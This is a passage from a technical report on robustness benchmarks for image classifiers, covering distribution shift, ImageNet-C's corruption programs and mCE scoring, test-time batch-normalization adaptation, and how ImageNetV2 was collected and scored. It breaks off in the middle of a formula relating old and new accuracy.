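# Robustness benchmarks made from corrupted or newly collected data: ImageNet-C, WILDS and their limits

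## What a robustness benchmark measures

A robustness benchmark is a standard test of how well a trained machine learning model handles data unlike its training data. Its makers find or create examples that differ from the training data in some way but still have a known correct answer, then count the model's mistakes on them. Many of the best-known benchmarks test models that name the object in a photograph, and a large share of those are based on one dataset, ImageNet.

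### The ordinary test set

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, such as a photograph, and returns one label $y$ from a fixed list. ImageNet's list has 1,000 entries, among them barbershop, pier and 120 breeds of dog. Nobody writes such a function by hand. Developers take a training set, meaning a large number of inputs with their labels attached, and adjust the function's parameters until its average error on those examples is small:

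$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples and $\ell$ is the loss, a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. Statisticians call this procedure empirical risk minimization (ERM). *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, explains that the "risk" is the expected loss over the whole population of data, which the average loss over the training examples estimates. ERM is the default way to train a model, and robustness researchers usually use it as the baseline.

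A model could drive that average to zero by memorizing every training example, so a low training error proves little. Researchers therefore keep some labeled examples back as a test set. The share of them that the model gets right is its accuracy, which estimates

$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(x)=y),$$

the probability of a correct answer on a fresh example from $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution behind the data. The estimate is good if the test set is large. About 10,000 examples pin the true accuracy down to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, and 50,000 bring that under half a point.

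*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version of ImageNet used since 2012, which has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organizers withheld the test labels, so most papers report accuracy on the validation images, which in practice serve as the test set. To find images for each class, the builders entered its name and synonyms into image search engines in several languages, then paid crowd workers to vote on whether each result showed the object. They collected the validation and test images later than the training images but by the same method, and split them at random.

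The test images resemble the training images by design, so a high score guarantees performance only on future data from the same distribution. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they already thought cancerous. ERM rewards any cue that lowers the average loss, as the ink did, and a test set full of the same ink marks would reward it too. But in a clinic that uses the network to make the diagnosis, the skin would not yet be marked. A cue like this, which predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere, is called a spurious correlation.

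One study's main finding is that models with the same architecture and training data, differing only in their random seed, scored about equally on held-out data but differently on other kinds of data. Training had picked one of many equally accurate functions more or less by accident. Adding more ImageNet-style test images would not show which models do well on other data, because they all score about equally on such images.

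### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested or used on. Test data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same source as the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they don't. The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors as $p(x,y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x) = p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$, and changing one factor at a time gives three types of shift.

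In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes while the relation $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. A pedestrian should still be labeled a pedestrian, but the brightness and contrast of the image differ from those in the training set.

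In **label shift**, the class proportions $p(y)$ change while the appearance of each class stays the same. For example, a disease becomes more common during an outbreak, but its symptoms don't change. ImageNet's validation set has exactly 50 images of each class, and no real stream of photographs is that evenly balanced, so almost any deployment of an ImageNet model involves some label shift.

In **concept shift**, the inputs stay the same but the right answer changes. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of soft drinks in the United States, where the same can is called a "soda" in one region and a "pop" in another.

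Real cases are messier, as in the textbook's example of a startup that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly, but it could do so using age, hormone levels, diet and many other differences unrelated to the disease, which would not have helped with actual patients.

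A robustness test only makes sense if the shift between training and test data is limited. If every "cat" were relabeled "dog" and every "dog" relabeled "cat", with the pictures unchanged, a model that sees only pictures could not detect the change, and it would be unreasonable to fail it for this. Robustness benchmarks exclude such cases by keeping the relation between input and label fixed. This leaves mostly covariate shift, along with changes in how common different groups of examples are.

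### Altered data and newly gathered data

One way to build a shifted test set is to apply a transformation $T$ to existing test images and keep their labels, so that each pair $(x, y)$ becomes $(T(x), y)$. ImageNet-C, the standard benchmark of this type, applies 15 programmed corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, to the ImageNet validation images. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls this a synthetic shift.

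The alternative is a natural shift, which by their definition uses only unmodified images. Researchers can photograph or download new images, as they did for ImageNetV2, which repeats ImageNet's collection procedure, and for ObjectNet, which shows household objects in varied scenes. They can also regroup existing data. WILDS, a collection of ten datasets, includes tissue slides from several hospitals. The model is trained on slides from some hospitals and tested on slides from another.

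Synthetic shifts are easy to produce and precisely controlled. The same photograph can be tested with and without fog, so a drop in accuracy can be attributed to the fog. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that isolated shifts make for clean experiments, but object that they often do not resemble the changes a deployed model meets. A new hospital differs from the old ones in many ways at once, and nobody can list them all. Data from a new hospital is therefore a better test of how a model will perform in deployment, but a drop in accuracy there is much harder to explain.

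### Keeping the label true

Both methods depend on label preservation, meaning that the label assigned to a shifted input must still be correct. If fog completely hides a dog in an image, a model's failure to answer "dog" should not count as an error.

*Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off in altering test images. Stronger alterations add more variety to the original test set but increase the risk of destroying the object in the image. Designers usually choose operations that should preserve the image's meaning, which limits what they can test.

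*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much corruption people can tolerate and still recognize an image. In the experiment, 7,718 people saw images under 14 different corruptions, for 200 milliseconds each, and chose among 16 categories. Each image had a score from 0 (untouched) to 1 (all visual information gone). As the score rose, human accuracy fell slowly at first, then quickly after a turning point that varied with the kind of corruption. For one type of noise, it was around 0.8. The settings on the corruption program are a poor guide to this score because the same setting affects different pictures differently. For example, extra brightness makes a dark photograph easier to make out but washes out a bright one.

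*SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal image representations, leaves out severity 5, the highest level in ImageNet-C, on the ground that the damage often obscures the target object. But under heavy Gaussian noise, above 0.85 on the scale used by Shen and colleagues, the three most robust models named objects more accurately than people did. Some of those images therefore still held enough information to identify the object, even if a person couldn't do so at a glance. Whether such images belong in the test depends on whether models should be judged against what a person could see or what the original photograph showed.

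New images raise a different problem, because someone has to confirm what is in them, and this is hard to do accurately. ImageNet's builders checked 1,500 test images, found 5 errors and reported 99.7% precision. But for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), seven trained annotators relabeled all 50,000 validation images from scratch. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the images showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% showed nothing from the 1,000 classes.

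Part of the gap between 0.3% and 12% probably arises because crowd workers were shown a proposed label and asked whether it applied, which encourages them to accept labels that are only nearly right. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that for nearly 40% of images, annotators select another label at least as often as the official one.

Label errors on this scale now limit what the ordinary score can show. Volkov and colleagues' counts imply that a model that always named a correct object would match the original label on at most 91.4% of the images that have a valid class. EVA-02, the strongest model they tested, scores 91.3% against the original labels. It also makes mistakes on correctly labeled images, so it must be reproducing some of the wrong labels.

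Label errors affect the two kinds of shifted ImageNet test set differently. A corrupted copy keeps the original's wrong labels, so they affect the scores on both. A new collection has its own errors, and if it has more of them than ImageNet, accuracy will drop even for a perfectly robust model. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of ImageNetV2's 10,000 images are mislabeled. That minimum of about 4% is well below ImageNet's 12%, so it does not show that ImageNetV2 has more errors. Taori and colleagues provide a more direct check by showing that people reach similar accuracy on both sets, which suggests that most of the models' drop on ImageNetV2 is a failing of the models.

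The risk of wrong labels is greatest when a benchmark's makers keep only the images that existing models get wrong. This is meant to make the test harder, but it also selects mislabeled images, because a correct answer is scored as an error when the label is wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 standard classifiers on the relabeled ImageNet images. Of the images that all 66 misclassified, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% overall. Human review after the filtering can fix this. ImageNet-A contains images that one network misclassified and people then checked, and about 10% of its labels are wrong, which is no worse than ImageNet. But the review costs money, and the set doesn't change after it is published.

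### Average case and worst case

"Robustness" has two meanings in this literature, and the formulas differ. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, the paper that introduced ImageNet-C, set them side by side. Corruption robustness is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(c(x))=y)\big].$$

Corruption robustness is a classifier's average accuracy on images from the ordinary distribution after a corruption $c$ from a set $C$ has been applied, with each corruption weighted by how often it occurs in the real world. The choice of corruption does not depend on the classifier. If $C$ held only fog and blur, equally common, a classifier with 70% accuracy in fog and 50% under blur would score 60%.

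Adversarial robustness assumes an opponent who does:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\;\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big).$$

As before, the probability is over examples $(x,y)$ from $\mathcal{D}$. Here $\delta$ is a pattern of small changes to the pixel values, $\|\delta\|_p$ measures its size, and $b$ is the limit on that size. The minimum selects the permitted pattern that lowers the classifier's accuracy most. As written, the formula uses one pattern for all images, but attacks in practice usually compute a new one for each. Keeping $b$ small preserves the label. In one of the tests that Taori and colleagues ran, no pixel value could change by more than 2 on a scale of 255, which leaves the object plainly visible.

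The corruptions in the average-case formula can be far larger than adversarial perturbations, and a person would usually notice them at once. The benchmarks in this report mostly measure the average case. The designers of a synthetic benchmark have to decide which corruptions go into $C$ and how much weight each one gets, and the score depends on both choices.

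## How ImageNet-C corrupts images and scores models

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by writing 15 corruption programs and running each on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images at five severities. This produced 75 altered copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. To score a trained model, a researcher runs it on every copy and counts how often its prediction differs from the original label.

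### The corruption programs

The programs fall into four families, and most of them imitate something that happens to real photographs.

| Family | Corruptions | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the graininess of light itself, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, textured windows, a camera moving quickly or toward the object |
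| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Precipitation, ice on the lens, fog, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting conditions, small local stretching, enlarged low-resolution images, file compression |

The released code defines each named corruption. YAMLE, a machine learning library, includes an adapted copy with the severity settings for full-size images. The code rescales each pixel's three color values to a range from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). After most corruptions, it sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

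Gaussian noise adds a separate random number to every color value $x$:

$$x' = x + \sigma z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

The noise level $\sigma$ is 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38 at severities 1 to 5. At severity 5, the size of a typical random number is more than a third of the distance from black to white.

Shot noise imitates a sensor that catches too few photons:

$$x' = \frac{\mathrm{Poisson}(c\,x)}{c}$$

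Here $c$ is the average number of photons that a fully bright spot would deliver, and it falls from 60 at severity 1 to 25, 12, 5 and finally 3 at severity 5. The noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{x/c}$, so it is stronger in bright areas than in dark ones. Photon counts are whole numbers, so at severity 5 every color value is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

The contrast program has no randomness. It pulls each value toward the image's average $\bar{x}$ for that color:

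$$x' = \bar{x} + c\,(x - \bar{x})$$

The factor $c$ falls from 0.4 at severity 1 to 0.05 at severity 5, where black and white are only 5% of the full range apart. This leaves about 13 of the usual 256 brightness levels for the whole picture.

For fog, the code first generates a random cloud pattern $p$ by filling in a grid at finer and finer scales, with smaller random variations at each step. It then mixes the pattern with the image:

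$$x' = (x + c\,p)\,\frac{m}{m + c}$$

Here $m$ is the brightest value in the original image. The fog density $c$ is 1.5 at severity 1 and 3 at severity 5. If $m = 1$, the original's contrast shrinks to 40% at severity 1 and 25% at severity 5. Severities 3 and 4 have the same density (2.5) and differ only in how rough the cloud is. Each image gets its own cloud. The formula ignores distance, although real fog hides far objects more than near ones.

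Severity levels can be compared only within one type of corruption. AlexNet, the 2012 network the benchmark uses as its reference, has an average error over the five levels of 56.5% for brightness and 92.3% for impulse noise.

### An extra corruption from saving the files

Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the corrupted images as lightly compressed JPEGs. An image from the Gaussian noise set therefore also has some compression damage, which is hard to see but can greatly affect a model's predictions.

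Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, compared the released files, which are compressed, with the same corruptions applied in memory. They tested one Inception v3 network trained normally and another trained on images with added Gaussian noise. On Gaussian noise applied in memory, the normal network averaged 40.3% accuracy across the severities and the noise-trained one 67.5%. On the released files they averaged 36.6% and 40.3%, so the noise-trained network lost most of its advantage. At severity 5, its accuracy fell from 57% to 10%. It had probably adapted to one exact kind of noise, and compression changes the fine structure of that noise.

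Scores from the two versions are therefore not interchangeable. The project's instructions, reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness*, strongly recommend the JPEG files so that everyone tests on identical images. Taori and colleagues ran both versions and counted them as separate tests.

### What a model may train on

ImageNet-C is meant to measure how well a model classifies images with corruptions that were not in its training data. People easily handle unfamiliar corruptions, such as a new photo filter. A model trained on the benchmark's 15 corruptions would score better without having improved on unfamiliar ones.

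*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), a draft that was later replaced, ruled out training on any of ImageNet-C's 75 test conditions. The 2019 version discourages such training and asks researchers to say clearly if they have done it. Researchers may train with cropping, mirroring and distortions that are not in the benchmark, such as uniform noise.

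Researchers still need some corrupted images for choosing settings, so the benchmark has four further corruptions, one per family:

- Speckle noise, which tends to be larger where the original pixel is brighter.
- Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors.
- Spatter, which puts rain or mud on the lens.
- Saturate, which makes colors stronger or weaker.

These do not count toward the score.

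A model can follow the rule and still train on something close to the test corruptions, because corruptions in the same family resemble one another. Ford and colleagues trained one network with Gaussian noise as the only corruption, yet its in-memory accuracy was 67.5% on shot noise and 66.4% on impulse noise, compared with 38.7% and 38.0% for the ordinary network. Training on a permitted noise might bring a similar gain, but it doesn't always. Hendrycks and Dietterich tried stability training with uniform noise, and it did not help even on the noise corruptions.

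### From error rates to mCE

Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the share of images that model $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, counting only its first choice. The corruption error (CE) adds up the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet:

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CEs, and lower is better. Papers write it as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100. An mCE of 75 means that, averaged over the corruptions, the model makes three-quarters as many mistakes as AlexNet, not that it is wrong on 75% of the images.

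A model can get a low mCE simply by being accurate on all images, so Hendrycks and Dietterich added a measure of how much a model loses. Relative CE subtracts each model's error on the clean images first:

$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

The average over the 15 corruptions is the relative mCE.

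ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, is an example of how the two scores can differ. Its error on clean images is 23.9%, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet. The table shows five of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions, with ResNet-50's errors calculated from the published, rounded CEs.

| Corruption | AlexNet error (%) | ResNet-50 error (%) | CE | Relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 71 | 80 | 104 |
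| Fog | 81.9 | 54 | 66 | 79 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 32 | 57 | 62 |
| Elastic | 64.6 | 55 | 85 | 146 |
| JPEG | 60.7 | 47 | 77 | 132 |

For JPEG compression, ResNet-50's error is 47% and AlexNet's is 60.7%, so ResNet-50's CE is about 77%. ResNet-50's error rises about 23 points above its clean level and AlexNet's rises 17, which gives a relative CE of 132%. Across all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50's CEs average to an mCE of 76.7%, and its relative CEs average 105.0%. So ResNet-50 makes about a quarter fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but its error rises slightly more from its clean level.

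The two scores can rank models in opposite orders. In an invented example with a single corruption, AlexNet's error rises from 40% to 80%.

| Model | Clean error (%) | Corrupted error (%) | CE | Relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 64 | 64/80 = 80 | 44/40 = 110 |
| B | 36 | 68 | 68/80 = 85 | 32/40 = 80 |

Model A has the better CE, and model B has the better relative CE. A is the better choice because it makes fewer mistakes on both clean and corrupted images. Even a model that gives the same answer for every image gets a perfect relative CE of 0, because corruption doesn't change its error rate. Relative mCE helps explain where a good mCE comes from, but it is a poor guide to which model to use.

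### ImageNet-P and flickering answers

Hendrycks and Dietterich released a companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, for much smaller changes, which they call perturbations. From each validation image they made short sequences of more than 30 frames, using ten kinds of perturbation. In one, for example, the picture slides sideways one pixel at a time. The score depends on how often the model changes its answer from one frame to the next. With $m$ sequences of $n$ frames each, there are $m(n-1)$ pairs of neighboring frames, and the flip probability is

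$$\mathrm{FP} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with two different answers}}{m(n-1)}$$

For noise sequences, the metric compares the model's prediction on each frame with its prediction on the clean first frame instead of the previous one. The mean flip rate is the model's flip probability divided by AlexNet's, averaged over the ten perturbations, and is 58.0 for ResNet-50.

ResNet-18's prediction changed between neighboring frames 15.6% of the time as a picture gradually changed scale. This score doesn't depend on the correct label, so a model that is consistently wrong counts as stable. The two benchmarks can also rank models differently. VGG-19, an older network, does worse than ResNet-18 on ImageNet-C (an mCE of 88.9 against 84.7) but better on ImageNet-P (a flip rate of 66.9 against 72.8).

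### What the first results showed

In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich tested the main image networks of the previous seven years, all trained on clean ImageNet images.

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
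| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell steadily, while relative mCE rose slightly overall. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that networks had become more accurate in general and that robustness "in itself has barely changed."

The conclusion that robustness barely changed depends on measuring the loss by subtraction. The published figures imply an average error on ImageNet-C of about 79% for AlexNet and 61% for ResNet-50, so AlexNet loses about 35 points of accuracy and ResNet-50 about 37. But AlexNet's accuracy on clean images is only 56.5%, while ResNet-50's is 76.1%, so ResNet-50 has more to lose. If a corruption left both networks with no correct answers, ResNet-50's relative CE would be 135. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) divides corrupted accuracy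 by clean accuracy instead, which is also valid. On that measure AlexNet keeps about 37% of its accuracy and ResNet-50 about 51%, which looks like real progress.

The later networks in the table improved on both scores. The clearest example is DenseNet-121, which is less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images but more accurate on corrupted ones. Larger versions of the same network also did better. DenseNet-161 reached an mCE of 66.4, and ResNeXt-101 beat the smaller ResNeXt by six points. Networks designed to be small did worse than larger ones of similar accuracy.

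Some changes to training or preprocessing also helped. ResNet-50's mCE fell from 76.7 to 69.3 when the training set also included images redrawn in the style of paintings, which made texture a less reliable cue. Evening out local contrast before classification instead lowered it to 74.5. Removing noise from the images first raised it to 82.1, probably because the filter also removed fine detail from images that had no noise. The best ResNet-50 result on the project's leaderboard later reached 53.6, with a clean error of 24.2%. Nearly all of that gain came from different training images, since the architecture and the clean accuracy hardly changed.

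### Hand-picked corruptions, equal weights

The formal definition of corruption robustness weights corruptions by how often they occur in the real world, but ImageNet-C does not estimate those frequencies. The mCE weights all 15 corruptions equally, so frosted glass counts as much as brightness, even though outdoor images often vary in daylight but are rarely taken through frosted glass. Equal weights can be defended as a neutral default because no single set of frequencies would suit every use.

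Equal weights are less neutral than they look, however, because some of the 15 corruptions are nearly the same test. Laugros and colleagues measured this by training copies of one network, each on a different corruption, and checking how far the benefit spread. Let $R^m_c$ be the share of its clean accuracy that model $m$ keeps under corruption $c$. If $m_1$ trained on corruption $c_1$, $m_2$ on $c_2$, and $m_0$ on clean images only, the overlap between the corruptions is

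$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R^{m_1}_{c_2} - R^{m_0}_{c_2}}{R^{m_2}_{c_2} - R^{m_0}_{c_2}} + \frac{R^{m_2}_{c_1} - R^{m_0}_{c_1}}{R^{m_1}_{c_1} - R^{m_0}_{c_1}}\right)\right\}$$

The first fraction compares how training on $c_1$ affects performance on $c_2$ with how training on $c_2$ itself does. An overlap of 1 means the two are interchangeable, and 0 means training on one doesn't help with the other. The noises overlapped heavily with one another, and all the corruptions that damage fine texture overlapped to a lesser extent. Two architectures gave very similar results. Laugros and colleagues also found two simple corruptions that overlap with none of the 15.

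They then split the list into the eight corruptions that overlap most (three noises, four blurs and pixelation) and the other seven. Robust training methods had helped mainly with the eight. ANT, which trains on noise chosen to be hard for the network, lowered ResNet-50's average CE from 81 to 60 on the eight, but only from 73 to 68 on the other seven. AugMix, which trains on blends of altered copies of each image, reached 66 on the eight and 65 on the seven.

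ANT therefore does better on the overlapping group, and AugMix does better on the other seven corruptions, which include snow, frost, fog and brightness. ANT leads by about two points on the official mCE, but AugMix would lead if those seven made up more than two-thirds of the score instead of 47%. That weighting could well be better for an outdoor camera exposed to plenty of weather and little noise, in which case the mCE would favor the wrong model. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) proposes sorting corruptions into categories and including the same number from each. This would stop near-duplicates from dominating the score, but someone would still have to decide which categories matter.

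### Fixed strengths and the AlexNet baseline

The five strengths were also a matter of judgment. Shen and colleagues sorted corrupted images into 40 equal bins according to how much visual information was lost, and counted a bin as covered if it held at least 20 images. ImageNet-C covered a small part of the range. A model could fail at a strength between or beyond the chosen settings without any effect on its mCE. Shen and colleagues instead draw strengths at random, group the results by the visual loss $v$, and average accuracy evenly from no loss to total loss:

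$$\mathcal{R} = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(0,1)}\left[\mathbb{P}\left(f(x') = y \mid v\right)\right]$$

Spreading severities evenly closes the gaps between the five fixed levels, but it is no more realistic, since real cameras produce ruined pictures less often than good ones. Other weightings may suit other uses. A test for vehicles in the Arctic, for example, might include more heavy snow.

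The fixed severity levels also become less useful as models improve. *SwordBench* tested CLIP, a model trained on captioned web images, and found that Gaussian noise visibly lowered accuracy only at severity 3 and above, and shot noise only at severity 4 and above. The milder levels then do little to distinguish strong models, but they still count toward every corruption error (CE).

Dividing by AlexNet's error is meant to make errors on easy and hard corruptions comparable. Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any baseline would work, even one that is always wrong, in which case mCE becomes the plain average error. The choice makes little difference for ResNet-50, whose plain average error is about 77% of AlexNet's, close to its official mCE of 76.7.

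Dividing by AlexNet's error has more effect on the score of a model with an unusual weakness. One extra percentage point of error on brightness adds 1.6 times as much to mCE as one on impulse noise, because AlexNet makes fewer mistakes on brightness. In relative mCE the factor is almost four, because the divisor is the rise in AlexNet's error from clean to corrupted images, which is 13 points for brightness and 49 for impulse noise. SqueezeNet, a very small network, handles JPEG compression badly while AlexNet handles it well, so SqueezeNet's relative CE for that corruption is 229, which raises its relative mCE from about 110 to 118.

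### Models that adjust to the incoming images

The standard protocol tests a model on each image in isolation. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) argue in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* that this makes models look less robust than they would be in many real uses. A factory camera with a dirty lens takes thousands of pictures with the same dirt on them, and a car's camera records hail for minutes during a hailstorm. A model could use these unlabeled images to adapt to the corruption.

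Their method relies on batch normalization, a component of most image networks of that period. It rescales each internal feature to a standard average and spread, using a mean and variance computed from the training images. Corruption shifts the features, so the stored figures no longer fit. Schneider and colleagues replace them with a mixture of the old figures and new ones from the incoming images:

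$$\bar{\mu} = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{train}} + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{new}}$$

They do the same for the variance. Here $n$ is the number of incoming images, and $N$ sets how much the old statistics count. The network's learned weights do not change.

| ResNet-50 trained with | mCE, no adaptation | mCE, 8 images | mCE, thousands of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
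| ANT | 63.4 | 56.1 | 53.6 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 |

For an ordinary ResNet-50, this adjustment helps more than training on painted images did. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) independently found much the same in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, where accuracy rose from 39.2% to 48.7% after adaptation on a few images, for instance 32. ANT beats AugMix without adaptation, but adaptation reverses their order. So a company whose cameras could adapt would choose the wrong training method if it relied on the standard mCE.

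Correcting the average and spread of a network's features brings back right answers on corrupted images, which would not happen if corruption had destroyed those features. Much of the useful information must therefore survive, and networks fail partly because it is on the wrong scale.

However, the argument depends on the incoming images sharing a corruption. In the main tests, every batch had one corruption at one severity. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled corruptions and severities together, ResNet-50's error barely fell, from 61.1% to 60.9%. A website that accepts photographs from the public is closer to the shuffled case than to the factory camera. The content of the images probably has to vary as well, because a camera that photographs one product all day would shift the averages for reasons unrelated to the corruption.

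Adapting to a single image avoids both requirements. With the training statistics as a strong prior, it still lowered ResNet-50's mCE to 71.4, about a third of the improvement from adapting to the full set. Schneider and colleagues recommend keeping the standard score and also reporting results for 8 images and for the full set, so that readers can use the result closest to their own case.

The method also requires a network with batch normalization and a shift simple enough for new averages to correct. Error stayed above 99% on the natural photographs of ImageNet-A. The benefit disappeared for networks first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. The smaller network's score went from 51.7 to 51.6, and the largest network's score worsened from 45.7 to 47.3.

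## Newly collected ImageNet test sets and what they cost

A corruption program changes how a photograph looks but leaves the same object in the same pose and place. To test a model on unfamiliar objects and settings, researchers have to find or take new pictures. Several groups have done this for ImageNet's classes, and models trained on ImageNet do worse on nearly every new set. How much worse depends on both the model and how people chose the pictures, and these two effects have been hard to separate.

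### ImageNetV2 repeats the original collection

By 2019, researchers had spent years tuning models on the same 50,000 validation images, so some of the apparent progress might have been adaptation to those particular pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by building a new test set the same way as the old one and running dozens of old and new models on both.

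They split the change in a model's error rate $L$ into three parts. Let $S$ be the old test set, $S'$ the new one, and $\mathcal{D}$ and $\mathcal{D}'$ the distributions behind them:

$$L_{S'} - L_S = \underbrace{(L_{S'} - L_{\mathcal{D}'})}_{\text{chance}} + \underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}'} - L_{\mathcal{D}})}_{\text{distribution}} + \underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}} - L_S)}_{\text{adaptation}}$$

The difference between a model's accuracy on the old and new test sets has three parts. The first is chance in which pictures were chosen for the new set, which with 10,000 images changes accuracy by at most about one percentage point either way. The second is the effect of any systematic difference between the old and new pictures. The third is how much years of tuning on the old images have raised the model's score on them.

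To keep the second part small, Recht and colleagues followed the original procedure closely. Almost all of ImageNet's validation images came from Flickr, so they searched Flickr for each class name and its synonyms. They began with photographs from the year after July 11, 2012, the day after ImageNet's final release, because pictures from the original period might have included near-copies of ImageNet images, and ImageNet might already have taken the good ones. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's relevance ranking may rely on models trained on ImageNet, which would favor pictures those models recognize. For classes with too few usable pictures, they widened the date range and tried other search terms, including translations. The searches produced 208,145 candidate images.

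Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then looked at grids of 48 pictures and ticked the ones that showed a given class. At least ten workers saw each grid, and the share who ticked a picture is its **selection frequency**. Each grid also contained a few original validation images, so the same workers judged both old and new pictures.

Selection frequency varies a lot between classes. Workers ticked nearly all the African elephants, but many took the class "nail", meaning the metal fastener, to mean fingernails. Recht and colleagues therefore matched each class separately. They sorted its validation images into five bins by selection frequency, then drew ten new images in the same proportions. If half of a class's validation images had a frequency of at least 0.8, about five of its ten new images did too.

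The main version of ImageNetV2, called MatchedFrequency, has 10,000 images covering all 1,000 classes. Two other versions use the same candidate images. Threshold0.7 has ten images per class that at least 70% of workers ticked, and TopImages has the ten per class that workers ticked most often.

| Version | Average selection frequency | Change in average accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 |
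| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The original validation images averaged 0.71 with the same workers. The images in all three versions came from the same website and went through the same review for wrong labels, yet accuracy differs by 14 points between the easiest version and the hardest. That is about the same as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks in the study, leaving out AlexNet and a small network of similar accuracy. How strictly the pictures are filtered can therefore change a score as much as years of work on models.

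### A large drop with almost the same ranking

On MatchedFrequency, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points for most models, but their order hardly changed.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | ImageNetV2 accuracy (%) | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
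| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

The best model of 2018 fell from 96% to 90% on the new test set in top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct label is among a model's five best guesses. The winners of the ImageNet competition had reached 89% in 2013 and 93% in 2014, so Recht and colleagues equated the loss with about five years of progress.

A straight line predicts the new accuracy well from the old:

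$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2$$

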